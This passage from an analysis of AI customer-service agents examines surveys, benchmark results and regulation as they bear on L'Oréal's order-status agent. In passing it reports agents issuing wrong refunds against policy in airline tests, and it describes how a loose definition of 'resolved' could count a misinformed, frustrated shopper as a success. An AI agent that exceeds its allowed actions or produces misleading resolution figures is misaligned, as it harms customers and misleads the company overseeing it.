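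"Shop and pay" combines two decisions, choosing a product and paying for it. Someone who would let software choose a mascara but wants to make the payment herself could reasonably answer no, as could someone who would let it reorder the same cleanser every two months but never choose a product for her. The 24% therefore measures willingness to delegate a whole purchase, and more people would probably delegate one part of it.

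Shoppers' feelings about AI agents that buy for them are a poor guide to how they feel about L'Oréal's order agent. A shopper could reasonably use the order agent every week and still refuse to let an agent buy for her. Asking where her parcel is gives the software no power over her money, and she can check the carrier's website if the answer looks wrong. If an agent buys the wrong shade of foundation, she has to notice the mistake, send the bottle back and wait for a refund.

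Surveys about AI in general are also only loosely relevant. EMARKETER cites one by Auth0, a login software company, in which 64% of consumers worldwide thought human agents understood their needs better than AI did. That matters much more to a customer whose new cream has given her a rash than to one who wants a delivery date. Rabanser and colleagues mention a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI. That worry included the effort of checking the AI's output, which is small when the question is about a parcel.

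Customers who say in a survey that they don't want to use an AI agent may still use one at midnight if they would otherwise have to wait until morning. Someone who is happy to use an agent for a simple question may also get angry if it is the only way to reach the company after something has gone wrong.

From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers who are stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A company subject to the rule will need people available for handovers even if its AI agent closes most conversations alone. The rule should also make it harder for companies to improve their resolution rates by hiding the option to reach an adviser.

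### Order status and harder requests

L'Oréal's agent tells customers where their parcels are. It can't issue a wrong refund, the most common kind of violation in the airline tests, unless L'Oréal gives it a tool for refunds. The low banking scores don't apply to it because an order question requires one customer's record and a few rules, rather than 19 documents. The retail scores of more than 80% probably understate how well a current model would do at this job, because many of those tasks require the agent to change an order, and an agent gets no credit for passing the customer to an adviser.

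The findings about real people do apply to an order agent. Shoppers will write it short, vague messages, and it still has to recognise what they want. Weak confidentiality would also be a problem, as would a loose definition of "resolved", particularly for parcels that the carrier has wrongly marked as delivered. Under such a definition, a case would count as resolved if a shopper read that her missing parcel had arrived and closed the window in disgust.

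Klarna's experience is relevant mainly to the requests that L'Oréal's agent hands over. Klarna's customers needed people when a fast answer wasn't good enough, and L'Oréal's advisers still handle those cases. That would change if L'Oréal let the agent cancel orders, change addresses or recommend products. Correcting a mistaken cancellation costs more than correcting a wrong delivery date. L'Oréal would first need to know how often the agent gets the same request right many times in a row, using messages written by L'Oréal's own customers.
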